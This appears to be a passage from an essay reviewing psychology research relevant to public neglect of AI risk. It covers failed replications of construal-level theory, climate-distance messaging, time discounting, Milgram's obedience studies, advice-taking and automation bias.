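The result for social distance goes against the theory, but a flaw in the questionnaire explains it. In a pretest, people rated the abstract descriptions as more positive overall than the concrete ones (d = 0.75). For example, the abstract "securing the house" sounds more admirable than the concrete "putting a key in the lock". Participants who imagined someone like themselves tended to choose the flattering description, which was usually the abstract one. When Calderon and colleagues estimated the effect of social distance for pairs of descriptions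 that sound equally positive, it almost disappeared (d = 0.006). The same correction raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12.

People could notice the distances. Each participant also rated the distance in a near or far version of one of the experiments they had not taken part in. "Next year" felt further away than "tomorrow" by d = 0.98, and a 5% chance felt further away than a 95% chance by d = 1.98. The questionnaire can also detect abstract thinking, since scores differed by d = 1.42 when researchers directly told people to think abstractly or concretely.

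Other replications had similar results. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already repeated two experiments on likelihood with more than 100 people each, where the originals had 20 and 34, and found no effect. In June 2025, at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), researchers presented a larger SIPS project, the *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025). They drew 20 published studies at random, which kept them from singling out weak ones, and repeated each with 2.5 times the original sample, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10, which is roughly a d of 0.2. The samples averaged about 326 people, too few to rule out small effects.

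### The defenders' replies

In a published commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory object that Calderon and colleagues' project suffered from inattentive participants, participants answering in a non-native language, poor translations, and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. Their reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication both show an effect of time.

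Calderon and colleagues' checks address some of these objections. About 17% of participants failed a question on what they had just read, but excluding them leaves the estimate for time at 0.08, although it is no longer statistically significant. The results also did not differ noticeably between countries or between the 15 languages, whereas they should have differed if bad translations had hidden a real effect. The defenders' objection to the distance ratings is stronger, because participants rated a short phrase such as "something taking place tomorrow" rather than the full task. Calderon and colleagues also concede that the questionnaire covers only whether people think about how or why an action is done, which is one part of what Trope and Liberman mean by abstraction.

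Calderon and colleagues also found an effect of time, though a small one, so the main disagreement is about its size. If one standard deviation more abstraction lowered feeling by 0.3 of a standard deviation, and one standard deviation less feeling lowered action by the same 0.3, moving an event from tomorrow to next year would reduce action by 0.08 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.007 of a standard deviation. Even the original 0.92 would give a reduction of only 0.08. The 0.3 figures are invented, but they are not small by the standards of psychology. Because multiplying moderate effects produces a small one, the defenders would need to show that time has a large effect on abstraction before it could explain much neglect of AI risk.

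### From abstract thought to weak feeling

Even if distance did make people think abstractly, they might not care less as a result. Trope and Liberman's work on later consequences is mostly about which features people weigh. They argue that people judge a distant option more by how desirable it is and a near one more by how feasible it is. Alexander Todorov, Amir Goren and Trope tested this in 2007 by asking people whether they would sign up for promotional campaigns. When the campaigns were less likely to take place, people were more willing to join the attractive ones and less willing to join the convenient ones. If people think about catastrophes in the same way, they should give more weight to how bad a distant catastrophe would be and less to the practical trouble of preventing it.

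Research on moral judgement raises the same problem. In 2008 Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged distant wrongs more harshly than near ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance weakens people's responses. Han Gong and Douglas Medin then found that people judged distant wrongs less harshly. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, by Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić, reported four larger studies intended to resolve the conflict. Distance in time had no systematic effect, but people judged socially distant wrongs more harshly, as Eyal and colleagues had found.

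Soderberg and colleagues found that distance had a medium-sized average effect on later judgements and behaviour. Calderon and colleagues ask how a tiny effect on abstraction could produce it. Publication bias may have inflated this effect too, or distance may change behaviour without making people think more abstractly. Concrete detail also moves people less reliably than charities have assumed, since naming a victim did not raise donations in the large replication.

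### Climate change

If distance reduces action in some other way, climate research should show it, since campaigners have long assumed that people do little about climate change because it seems remote. This assumes both that people see climate change as distant and that they would do more if they saw it as near.

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed opinion polls, 27 of them according to Reynolds's (2024) summary for the British Psychological Society, and found that most people think climate change is happening now and close by. Some distance remains, though. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* notes that people are still more likely to expect climate change to harm others than themselves.

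The evidence that people act more when a danger seems near is mixed. *Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which people who saw climate change as more distant were less concerned about it. But of the 26 studies that van Valkengoed and colleagues examined on whether closeness is linked to climate action, only nine found a link, according to the news report *Study: Most people view climate change as a very important issue* (2023). The correlation between distance and lower concern is also hard to interpret. People who doubt that climate change is real will call it distant and will also be unconcerned, so distance may not be the cause of their lack of concern. Part of the correlation is true by definition, because one kind of psychological distance is thinking that something is unlikely.

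Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who reads the message that makes the danger seem near. The review covered 30 such experiments, and Grist reported that over 80% of them found no evidence that the message worked. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes one experiment in which making climate change feel imminent had no effect by itself, but increased climate-friendly intentions and behaviour when participants also learned that other people were acting.

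The largest test had more favourable results, but only for beliefs. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to make climate change feel close strengthened belief in the threat the most, but by only 2.3%. None of the 11 led people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

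*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) reports a field experiment in Australia that did change behaviour slightly. Before the 2023 wildfire season, Nobel and Hiscox worked with a bank to email 12,985 homeowners in fire-prone areas. Some received a general message about protecting their homes, and others received one that named their suburb. Of those whose suburb was named, 0.96% clicked through to learn more, compared with 0.48% of the rest.

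The click rate doubled, but that is about one extra click for every 200 emails, and a click doesn't show that someone went on to clear their gutters. Nobel and Hiscox suggest that naming the suburb made the fire feel closer and appealed to people's attachment to the place. The name may also just have caught their attention. Everyone in the experiment already lived where fires happen, so the message did not have to convince anyone that a remote danger was near.

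Not all of these results apply to AI. People can see floods and heatwaves, so a poll finding that they regard climate change as present is not evidence of how they regard a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The experiments are more relevant because they tested whether people did more about a danger when it seemed nearer, and usually they didn't. Trials comparing near and far AI harms test this more directly.

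### Time discounting

People may also do little about a distant danger because they care less about later harms, however they picture them. Economists call this time discounting. In its simplest form, a person who discounts at a yearly rate r gives a harm t years away a weight of

1 / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a harm five years away keeps 78% of its weight and a harm 30 years away keeps 23%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the person thinks abstractly. Someone can know the exact date and amount of a future bill and still care about it less than one due today.

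Time discounting and Trope and Liberman's construal-level theory sometimes predict opposite behaviour. Discounting always makes a later event count for less, whereas construal-level theory predicts that an option's main attraction will count for more as the option moves further away, and its practical details for less. This would explain why a lecturer happily accepts an invitation to speak next year and regrets it when the week arrives. The failed replications of construal-level theory are therefore not evidence against time discounting, and discounting is not evidence that people think about AI too abstractly.

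Researchers could separate the effects of delay and vagueness by varying one at a time. If people care less when the same detailed catastrophe moves from five years away to 30, they may be discounting it. If they care less when a vague description replaces a detailed one with the same date and probability, the vagueness is the cause. Both problems often arise in messages about disasters. Nobel and Hiscox point out that a homeowner who clears the gutters does the work now for a benefit that may come years later or never. An email that names the homeowner's suburb may make the danger less vague, but it doesn't change when the benefit would come.

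When someone expects dangerous AI in 50 years, or thinks it very unlikely, that "distance" is just her forecast. The way to correct a wrong forecast is with evidence about AI, and a message that makes the catastrophe feel closer could mislead her if her forecast is right.

### What "too abstract" can still mean

Construal-level theory no longer provides reliable support for the claim that AI risk is too abstract to move people. The best estimates of distance's effect on thinking are close to zero, and messages that make a danger seem near rarely change what people do.

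A risk can also be abstract because people have no specific picture of it, however near they think it is. The experiments on distance don't test this, because they asked about familiar activities, such as locking a door or painting a room, which participants can easily imagine whether they happen tomorrow or next year. People who expect extinction through AI within five years may have no clearer idea of how it would happen than people who expect it in 50. A detailed scenario would give them a picture, but, as the experiments on floods and earthquakes showed, added detail can also make an event seem more probable than it is.

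## Experiments on obeying authority

The claim that people give authorities too much weight is well known in large part because of experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Milgram had in mind the Nazi death camps, where large numbers of people helped commit murder on command. He wanted to know how far an ordinary person would go in hurting a stranger because someone in charge told him to.

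### Milgram's procedure

Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) describes a condition with 40 men aged 20 to 50. Each received $4.50 for coming to what he thought was a study of memory, and could keep the money whatever happened. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who posed as a second volunteer. The two drew slips of paper to assign the roles of teacher and learner, but both slips said "Teacher", so the real volunteer was always the teacher and the accountant the learner.

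The experimenter, who taught biology and wore a grey technician's coat, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The experimenter said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause "no permanent tissue damage". The teacher sat at a fake shock generator with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels above the switches rose from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", with only "XXX" over the last two. To convince the teacher that the machine worked, the experimenter gave him a real 45-volt shock.

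The teacher then read out word pairs and tested the learner. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move up one switch for the next mistake. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for every right one. He made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again after 315 volts and made no sound after that.

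If the teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order. He began with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that continuing was absolutely essential, and finally said, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) went to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five refused to go past that level, four stopped after 315 volts and the other five stopped between 330 and 375. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students for predictions, and on average they expected 1.2% of people to reach the end. With only 40 men, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 50% to 78%, but even its lower end is far above the students' prediction. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter.

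The 65% is not an estimate of how often people obey in general. Milgram first planned to study group pressure. Reynolds notes that Milgram meant to test people alone only as a control, until volunteers in the pilot obeyed without any group. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology's view of human nature, cites historical work suggesting that Milgram then adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance.

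### How far obedience varied

Milgram ran 23 conditions with 20 or 40 participants in each. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts would have meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants in those 21 conditions, 323 (43.6%) went to the maximum of 450 volts. The table gives some of the conditions.

| What happened in the condition | Went to 450 volts |
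|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Learner cried out from the next room (the baseline) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Participant held the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter left and could be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
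| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chose the voltage himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Haslam and colleagues coded the conditions for 14 features, then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of full obedience when the others stayed the same. Eight features made a difference. For example, people obeyed less when the experimenter gave no order to raise the voltage, was out of the room or disagreed with a second experimenter. They also obeyed less when fellow teachers refused, when the learner was physically closer and when the learner was someone they knew personally. They obeyed more when someone else pressed the switch.

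The eighth feature was the legitimacy of the person in charge. Contrary to expectation, obedience was somewhat higher when an apparent fellow volunteer took over from the researcher. Haslam and colleagues suspect a statistical artefact, because the two conditions with a volunteer in charge also differed in other ways. When the experimenter gave the volunteer authority to set the shocks, 55% of participants continued to the end, compared with 20% when the volunteer only suggested the levels.

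The prestige of the setting made no detectable difference to obedience. In a dingy office in Bridgeport, an industrial city, 47.5% of Milgram's participants obeyed fully. When he had earlier run the same script at Yale with a different pair of actors, 50% did. Textbooks often conclude that the university's name added to the pressure, but they compare Bridgeport with a different Yale condition, in which 62.5% obeyed.

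Participants were much more likely to go to 450 volts when explicitly ordered to raise the shock (49%) than when nobody told them to (12%). These comparisons are rough because several features appeared in only one condition. The estimate for conflicting experimenters, for example, rests on 20 people. Milgram also ran the conditions one after another over about ten months, so some of the differences may reflect who volunteered when.

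### When authorities disagree

In the condition with conflicting experimenters, one experimenter told the participant to stop and the other told him to go on. Of all the conditions, this is the closest to public debate about AI, in which some experts warn of extinction and others dismiss the idea. Milgram reported in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, that nearly everyone stopped almost as soon as the disagreement began, at 150 volts. Because the first part of the session ended at 150 volts, Haslam and colleagues used a second part, and found that 4 of the 20 participants went to the end.

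In the baseline condition, 25 people obeyed fully and 15 did not, so the odds of full obedience were 1.67. When the experimenters were in conflict, the odds were 4 to 16, or 0.25, almost seven times lower. The regression, which allows for the other features, gives a similar ratio of about 7.5. The presence of a second experimenter doesn't explain the drop, because in another condition one of two experimenters took the learner's place while the other gave the orders, and 13 of 20 participants shocked the experimenter in the learner's place to the end.

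Most participants were plainly distressed and probably wanted to stop, so when authorities disagreed, the experimenter who told them to stop gave them permission to do what they preferred. Their stopping is therefore weak evidence that people think for themselves when authorities disagree. In one of the conditions that Haslam and colleagues left out, all 20 participants stopped when the experimenter told them to, even though the learner urged them to continue. If disagreement between authorities frees people to follow their own preference, people who hear both warnings and reassurances about AI may side with whichever requires less of them. That is an extrapolation, because Milgram never tested a case in which the harmless choice was also the inconvenient one.

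### Partial replications

For ethical reasons, researchers can no longer run Milgram's full procedure. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) introduced a shortened version that ends at the tenth switch, 150 volts. In the condition Burger copied, this is where the learner first demands to be let out. In Burger's main condition, 70% of participants were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% (33 of 40) in Milgram's. Of those 33, 26 (79%) reached the end, at 450 volts. If Burger's participants had continued at the same rate, about 55% of them would have reached the end. In 2017, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues used the short version with 80 people in Poland, and 90% pressed the tenth switch.

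The Polish group has since varied the authority. In *Doubting the power of prestige* (2025), Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues changed the location of the study and whether participants thought they were helping science or a commercial marketing test. FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a database of replications, quotes their conclusion that obedience was close to Milgram's and that neither change had a significant effect. *Authority Knows No Gender* (Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero, 2025) varied the sex of the experimenter in a laboratory study of 80 people, and *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people obeyed equally whether a woman or a man was in charge.

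In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) had half of their 80 participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner the material before testing him on it. Of those who had taught him, 77.5% went to 150 volts, compared with 90% of those who only tested him. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13), though the experimenter did have to prod the participants who had taught him more often. Grzyb and Dolinski write that the few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" later behaviour, which is far more than these results support.

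Stopping at 150 volts leaves the most disturbing part of Milgram's result untested, because a person who presses the tenth switch has not yet heard the learner scream for several minutes and then fall silent. Grzyb and Dolinski also removed the learner's demand to be let out, so their participants could reach the last switch without overriding an explicit refusal. In the condition that Milgram published in 1963, all 40 men passed 150 volts and 14 refused later, so a study that ended at 150 volts would have recorded complete obedience.

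The early stop also makes differences between conditions hard to detect. When nine in ten people reach the last permitted switch, there are few refusals to compare, and an effect of prestige that first appears at 300 volts would not show up. The Polish result on prestige is more convincing because it agrees with Milgram's Bridgeport condition, where participants could continue to the maximum voltage.

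Some laboratories now count refusals over many separate orders instead of recording a single breaking point. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, an experimenter ordered officer cadets to shock another person on 80 trials and not to shock them on 40 others. The cadets earned €0.05 for each shock and were told explicitly that they could refuse. This design measures obedience more finely, but it removes much of the pressure that made Milgram's experiment notable.

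### The recordings in the archive

Audio recordings of Milgram's sessions, held at Yale, have raised doubts about what the participants thought they were doing. Milgram wrote that, with few exceptions, the men in his 1963 paper believed the shocks were real. When he asked how painful the last shocks had been, their average rating was 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz later listened to interviews that the experimenter had secretly recorded with 91 participants immediately after their sessions. As Reynolds describes the findings, most of these participants doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. Both reports can be true, since a shock can hurt badly without injuring anyone, as the experimenter had told the participants.

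Milgram's research assistant, Taketo Murata, compared how strongly participants said they had believed the shocks were real with how far they had gone. In most conditions, those who fully believed gave weaker shocks than those who had doubts. If these beliefs influenced how far participants went, the reported obedience rates overstate how many people will knowingly hurt someone on command. But participants stated their beliefs after the experiment, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a motive to remember having doubts.

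Both the experimenter and the participants also depart from the script in the recordings. Haslam and colleagues point out that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods. In a 2026 paper in *Political Psychology*, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy examined how well the participants followed the rules. They checked each shock in 136 full recordings, taken from four conditions close to the baseline, against the five steps in the instructions (Petrova, 2026, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*). The teacher had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer.

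None of the participants who went to 450 volts followed all five steps throughout. They always pressed the switch, but on average 48.4% of their shock sequences contained at least one violation. The most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it. Those who eventually refused broke the rules in 30.6% of their sequences before they quit, and several of them made no mistakes.

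Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the memory study had collapsed, that obedient participants were no longer serving orderly science, and that the experimenter's silence about the violations added to the pressure on them. The recordings support the first conclusion best. The gap between 48.4% and 30.6% is harder to interpret because violations were rare at first and rose sharply as the protests grew. People who quit early gave fewer of these late, chaotic shocks, which could account for part of the gap. As Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge, recordings also can't show whether someone skipped a step out of panic, forgetfulness or a wish to get the session over with.

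### Rival explanations

Milgram explained obedience by proposing that people enter an agentic state, in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and hand over responsibility for what they do. If so, obedient participants should blame the experimenter. Just under 60% of the obedient participants whose interviews were recorded said they had been following instructions. But when Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, the obedient ones gave only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves.

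Critics also note that only the fourth of the experimenter's prods to continue was an outright order, and that it always led to refusal, whereas the politer ones usually worked. People who saw themselves as instruments of an authority should obey an order at least as readily as a polite request. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, reply that a polite request from an authority can be heard as a command, and that the fourth prod's wording, "no other choice", contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave. They may be right, but in Milgram's 1963 description, the promise was only that participants could keep their payment.

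Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, propose instead that people obey out of "engaged followership", meaning that they identify with the experimenter and believe in his cause. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.) Obedience should then rise when the cause seems worthwhile and fall when people identify with the victim. Their account explains why an appeal to the needs of the experiment worked better than an order, and why so few people continued to the end when the learner was a friend or relative.

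Direct tests have given the theory less support. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, ran an online task modelled on Milgram's and told some participants that it served neuroscience and others that it served social science. The neuroscience group continued for longer in two studies but not in a third. The theory also predicted that the marketing version in Poland would reduce obedience, and it didn't. *The effect of experimenter identification on disobedience* (2026) linked refusal to several things, including how responsible people felt and how much they valued authority, and concluded that identification with the experimenter was not enough to explain it. The violations on the recordings also fit the theory poorly, because people who cared about the memory study would presumably have tried to let the learner hear the questions.

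A third possibility is that participants found it too embarrassing to defy the experimenter to his face. Milgram noticed that they dreaded seeming arrogant or rude. If this is the main reason, obedience should fall sharply when people can stop without a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis by Raphaël Künstler, who sorted Milgram's conditions by whether stopping required one. An average of 54.61% of participants went to the end in conditions where it did, compared with 11.25% where it didn't. Künstler sorted the conditions long after their results were public, so the difference is less impressive than a successful prediction would be. But some of Milgram's participants also secretly gave weaker shocks than they were supposed to once the experimenter had left the room, as someone would who wanted to avoid both hurting the learner and having an argument.

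All three theories predict the fall in obedience when two experimenters conflict, so that condition can't distinguish between them. The participant has no single authority to obey and no united scientific cause to believe in, and he can stop by agreeing with one experimenter, without openly refusing. The condition without an order, in which participants chose the voltage themselves, is more informative. The scientific cause was the same and the experimenter was still in the room, but only one person in 40 went up to the highest voltage.

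### Obeying an order and believing a claim

*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* treats a feeling of conflict as part of obedience, because the person complies with a demand they think is wrong. Someone who believes an official's assurance that AI is safe feels no such conflict. Nobody has given her an order or is watching her reaction. Obedience fell when Milgram's experimenter left the room or stopped giving orders, so his results give little reason to expect a distant official's opinion to influence people as strongly. They also don't show that its influence would be weak, because Milgram measured what people did rather than what they believed.

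Belief did play some part in participants' obedience. The experimenter told those who asked about injuries that the shocks caused no permanent damage, and many seem to have believed him. They were right to, since the learner received no shocks. A participant who assumed that Yale would not let him kill a stranger was right about the university's reliability, so his trust was not authority bias. The number of people who reached 450 volts therefore does not measure how many trusted the experimenter too much.

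Milgram's work bears more directly on people inside AI companies and governments, such as an engineer whose manager tells her to release a system she considers dangerous, but the comparison is still loose. Milgram's participants had under an hour and nobody to consult, while the engineer has weeks to think and colleagues who may refuse with her. When two colleagues refused in Milgram's experiment, full obedience fell to 10%. The engineer also risks losing her salary, which his participants did not. A researcher who had worked on the recordings told PsyPost (2016) that psychologists still lacked an adequate theory of how Milgram's findings relate to abuses of authority outside the laboratory. To find out whether people believe authorities too readily about a distant risk, researchers need to give participants a claim instead of an order, from a source of known reliability.

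## Experiments on believing experts, officials and machines

Most of what people know about the age of the Earth or the safety of a medicine comes from what others tell them. Someone who can't check a claim herself often has no better option than to defer to an expert or official. Whether she defers too much depends on how reliable the source is.

### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose two people estimate the same quantity, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the judge's typical error is σ_j and the adviser's is σ_a, the judge does best by giving the advice a weight of

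w = σ_j² / (σ_j² + σ_a²)

and keeping the rest of the weight on her own estimate. An equally accurate adviser deserves 0.5. One whose errors are half as large deserves 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and one whose errors are twice as large still deserves 0.2. As *Context of advice*, a chapter of an Oxford doctoral thesis, puts the rule, a judge should weight an adviser who is at least as good as she is at least as heavily as herself.

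Psychologists measure the weight people actually give. A participant makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise her own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that she closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, hears an expert say 20% and settles on 6.5%, the weight she gives the expert's estimate is (6.5 − 2)/(20 − 2) = 4.5/18 = 0.25. She seems to have moved half as far as she should if the expert's judgment is as good as her own. But with small probabilities the result depends heavily on the scale. Her odds rose about 3.4-fold, from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 14, and another 3.6-fold rise would have taken her to the expert's figure. On a log-odds scale, which forecasters often use to combine probabilities, she closed 49% of the gap. Anyone claiming that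 people underweight expert forecasts of extinction would have to justify their choice of scale.

### Why people discount advice

In most experiments, people estimate an ordinary quantity, such as the calories in a meal or the distance between two cities, and can revise their estimate after seeing an adviser's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Across 129 samples with 17,296 participants, it averaged 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Publication bias may have inflated this figure, and the usual scoring also inflates it by counting a move away from the advice as zero instead of a negative number. People therefore tend to give advice too little weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. This is evidence against a general habit of over-trusting others, although most of the advisers were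 anonymous figures on a screen, not authorities.

The average also obscures differences in how people respond to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 judgements from 49 experiments, distinguishing between people who ignored the advice, adopted it outright or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some experiments people more often ignored the advice. Relatively few adopted it outright, which suggests that people do not routinely replace their own judgement with an adviser's.

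People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the Oxford thesis, adds that discounting may be sensible outside the laboratory, where advisers can be careless or dishonest and trusting them too much can do serious harm. On that view, participants are following a habit that is useful elsewhere but makes their estimates less accurate in the experiment.

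People take more advice when they think the adviser is good. The average weight they gave advice was 0.48 when the adviser was described as an expert or as otherwise reliable, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.32 when the adviser was described as poor. Even the expert label raised the weight only to about what an adviser as good as the participant would deserve. But participants usually had only the description to go on, so a false claim of expertise would probably have influenced them as much as a true one.

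People can give advice too much weight when a task is hard. In 2007 Francesca Gino and Don Moore compared easy and hard versions of an estimation task where the advice deserved the same weight in each. Participants gave it too little weight in the easy version and too much in the hard one. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 over alleged data misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so the result needs independent support. The pooled experiments provide some. When participants knew nothing about the adviser, they gave the advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts.

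An adviser's confidence also affects whom people prefer to listen to. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people forecasts from two imaginary financial advisers, and most tended to prefer the adviser whose forecasts were more extreme and overconfident. The chance that AI will cause human extinction is hard to estimate, and some people who offer estimates are very sure of themselves, so if over-trust in human experts is a problem anywhere, it should be a problem on questions like this.

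### Telling people what experts agree on

Researchers have tested deference to a whole profession by telling people how many of its members agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment on 10,527 people recruited online, some of whom read that scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing climate change. Reading this made their beliefs about the level of agreement more accurate by d = 0.47, meaning that a random person who read the message would be more accurate than a random person who didn't about 63% of the time. Part of that effect may be recall, since they had just read the answer.

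The message had smaller effects on questions less closely related to it. It raised belief in climate change and worry about it only slightly, and it did not directly raise support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis made no difference. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* also found larger effects among people who trusted climate scientists less, probably because they started with lower estimates of the agreement and had more to correct.

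Expert opinion can change behaviour when the action is simple and personal. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed nearly 10,000 Czech doctors and found that about 90% trusted the vaccines, while members of the public most often guessed 50%. The researchers told the true figure to a randomly chosen group from a sample of 2,101 adults. Vaccination in that group rose by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted through the nine months of the study. These people's deference to doctors was not a bias, because the doctors knew more about vaccines than they did.

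Someone who learns that doctors trust a vaccine can book an appointment, but there is no comparable next step for someone who learns that scientists worry about the climate or AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, just as scepticism about climate science delayed policy, though it adds that undue alarm can also do harm. The comparison with climate science is weak in one respect, because a climate message can report near-unanimity among experts, while an honest message about AI would have to report disagreement.

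### Who describes the risk

The most direct test for AI would give everyone the same warning and vary only who issues it. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes such an experiment with 635 Chinese adults. In April 2026, each participant looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. The post described either a visible or an invisible AI risk and appeared to come from scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI.

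The public record contains the design and the raw data but no results. About 53 people saw each of the 12 versions of the post, so a comparison between two versions would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about d = 0.54. Pooling both kinds of risk lowers that to about 0.38, which is still larger than most effects of a few words on a label. The outcomes include fear of AI, trust in AI and the credibility of the post, but not the estimated probability of a catastrophe, so the data can't show whether any source made people's estimates too high or too low.

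*Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in China in which 102 students saw negative posts about AI that appeared to come from influencers with high or low expertise. Oddly, the students rated AI as more useful and easier to use when the critic seemed more expert. The expert profiles were modelled partly on company executives and people who recommend AI products, so they may have reminded students what AI can do. The sample was small and the study measured views of AI as a product, but the result is a reason not to assume that an expert's warning always makes people more cautious.

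*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and trusted both more when they matched. When the warnings conflicted, participants tended to follow the more serious one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

When two experimenters disagreed, most of Milgram's participants made the easy choice and stopped. Heeding a serious warning usually takes more effort than ignoring it, yet people don't always treat disagreement between authorities as permission to do nothing. But the participants in China reported what they would do about a familiar kind of disaster. Following the more serious warning about AI could require years of regulation, rather than the few days of preparation needed for a storm.

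### Labels that make little difference

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

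Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more) and 0.11 points more than with no label (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). Neither difference was statistically significant. Most readers believed the labels, so disbelief can't explain the result. Among older readers, though, support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label.

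The two comparisons together imply that calling the author a policy expert added only about one point over saying nothing about the author. Taken alone, that suggests people respond more to a message's content than to its author. However, the researchers designed all the messages to cite evidence and expert endorsements, so every reader saw expert support, with or without a label. They also chose policies on which few people have firm views. Because both labels described the author as an expert, the experiment can't show how people would respond to an author with no expertise.

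### Machines as authorities

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its advice when it is wrong. The report finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but says that the size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

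Researchers can measure automation bias by counting the cases in which a person first gives the right answer and then changes it to match a machine's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, recommends this approach because it separates automation bias from other errors. It also cites an earlier meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who would be wrong in 20% of cases without the software would be wrong in about 25% when it gave wrong advice.

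Counting only these errors would make any use of a machine look bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. People rely on a machine appropriately when they can tell its good advice from its bad and follow only the good.

By this standard, people did poorly in the experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others. Those who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

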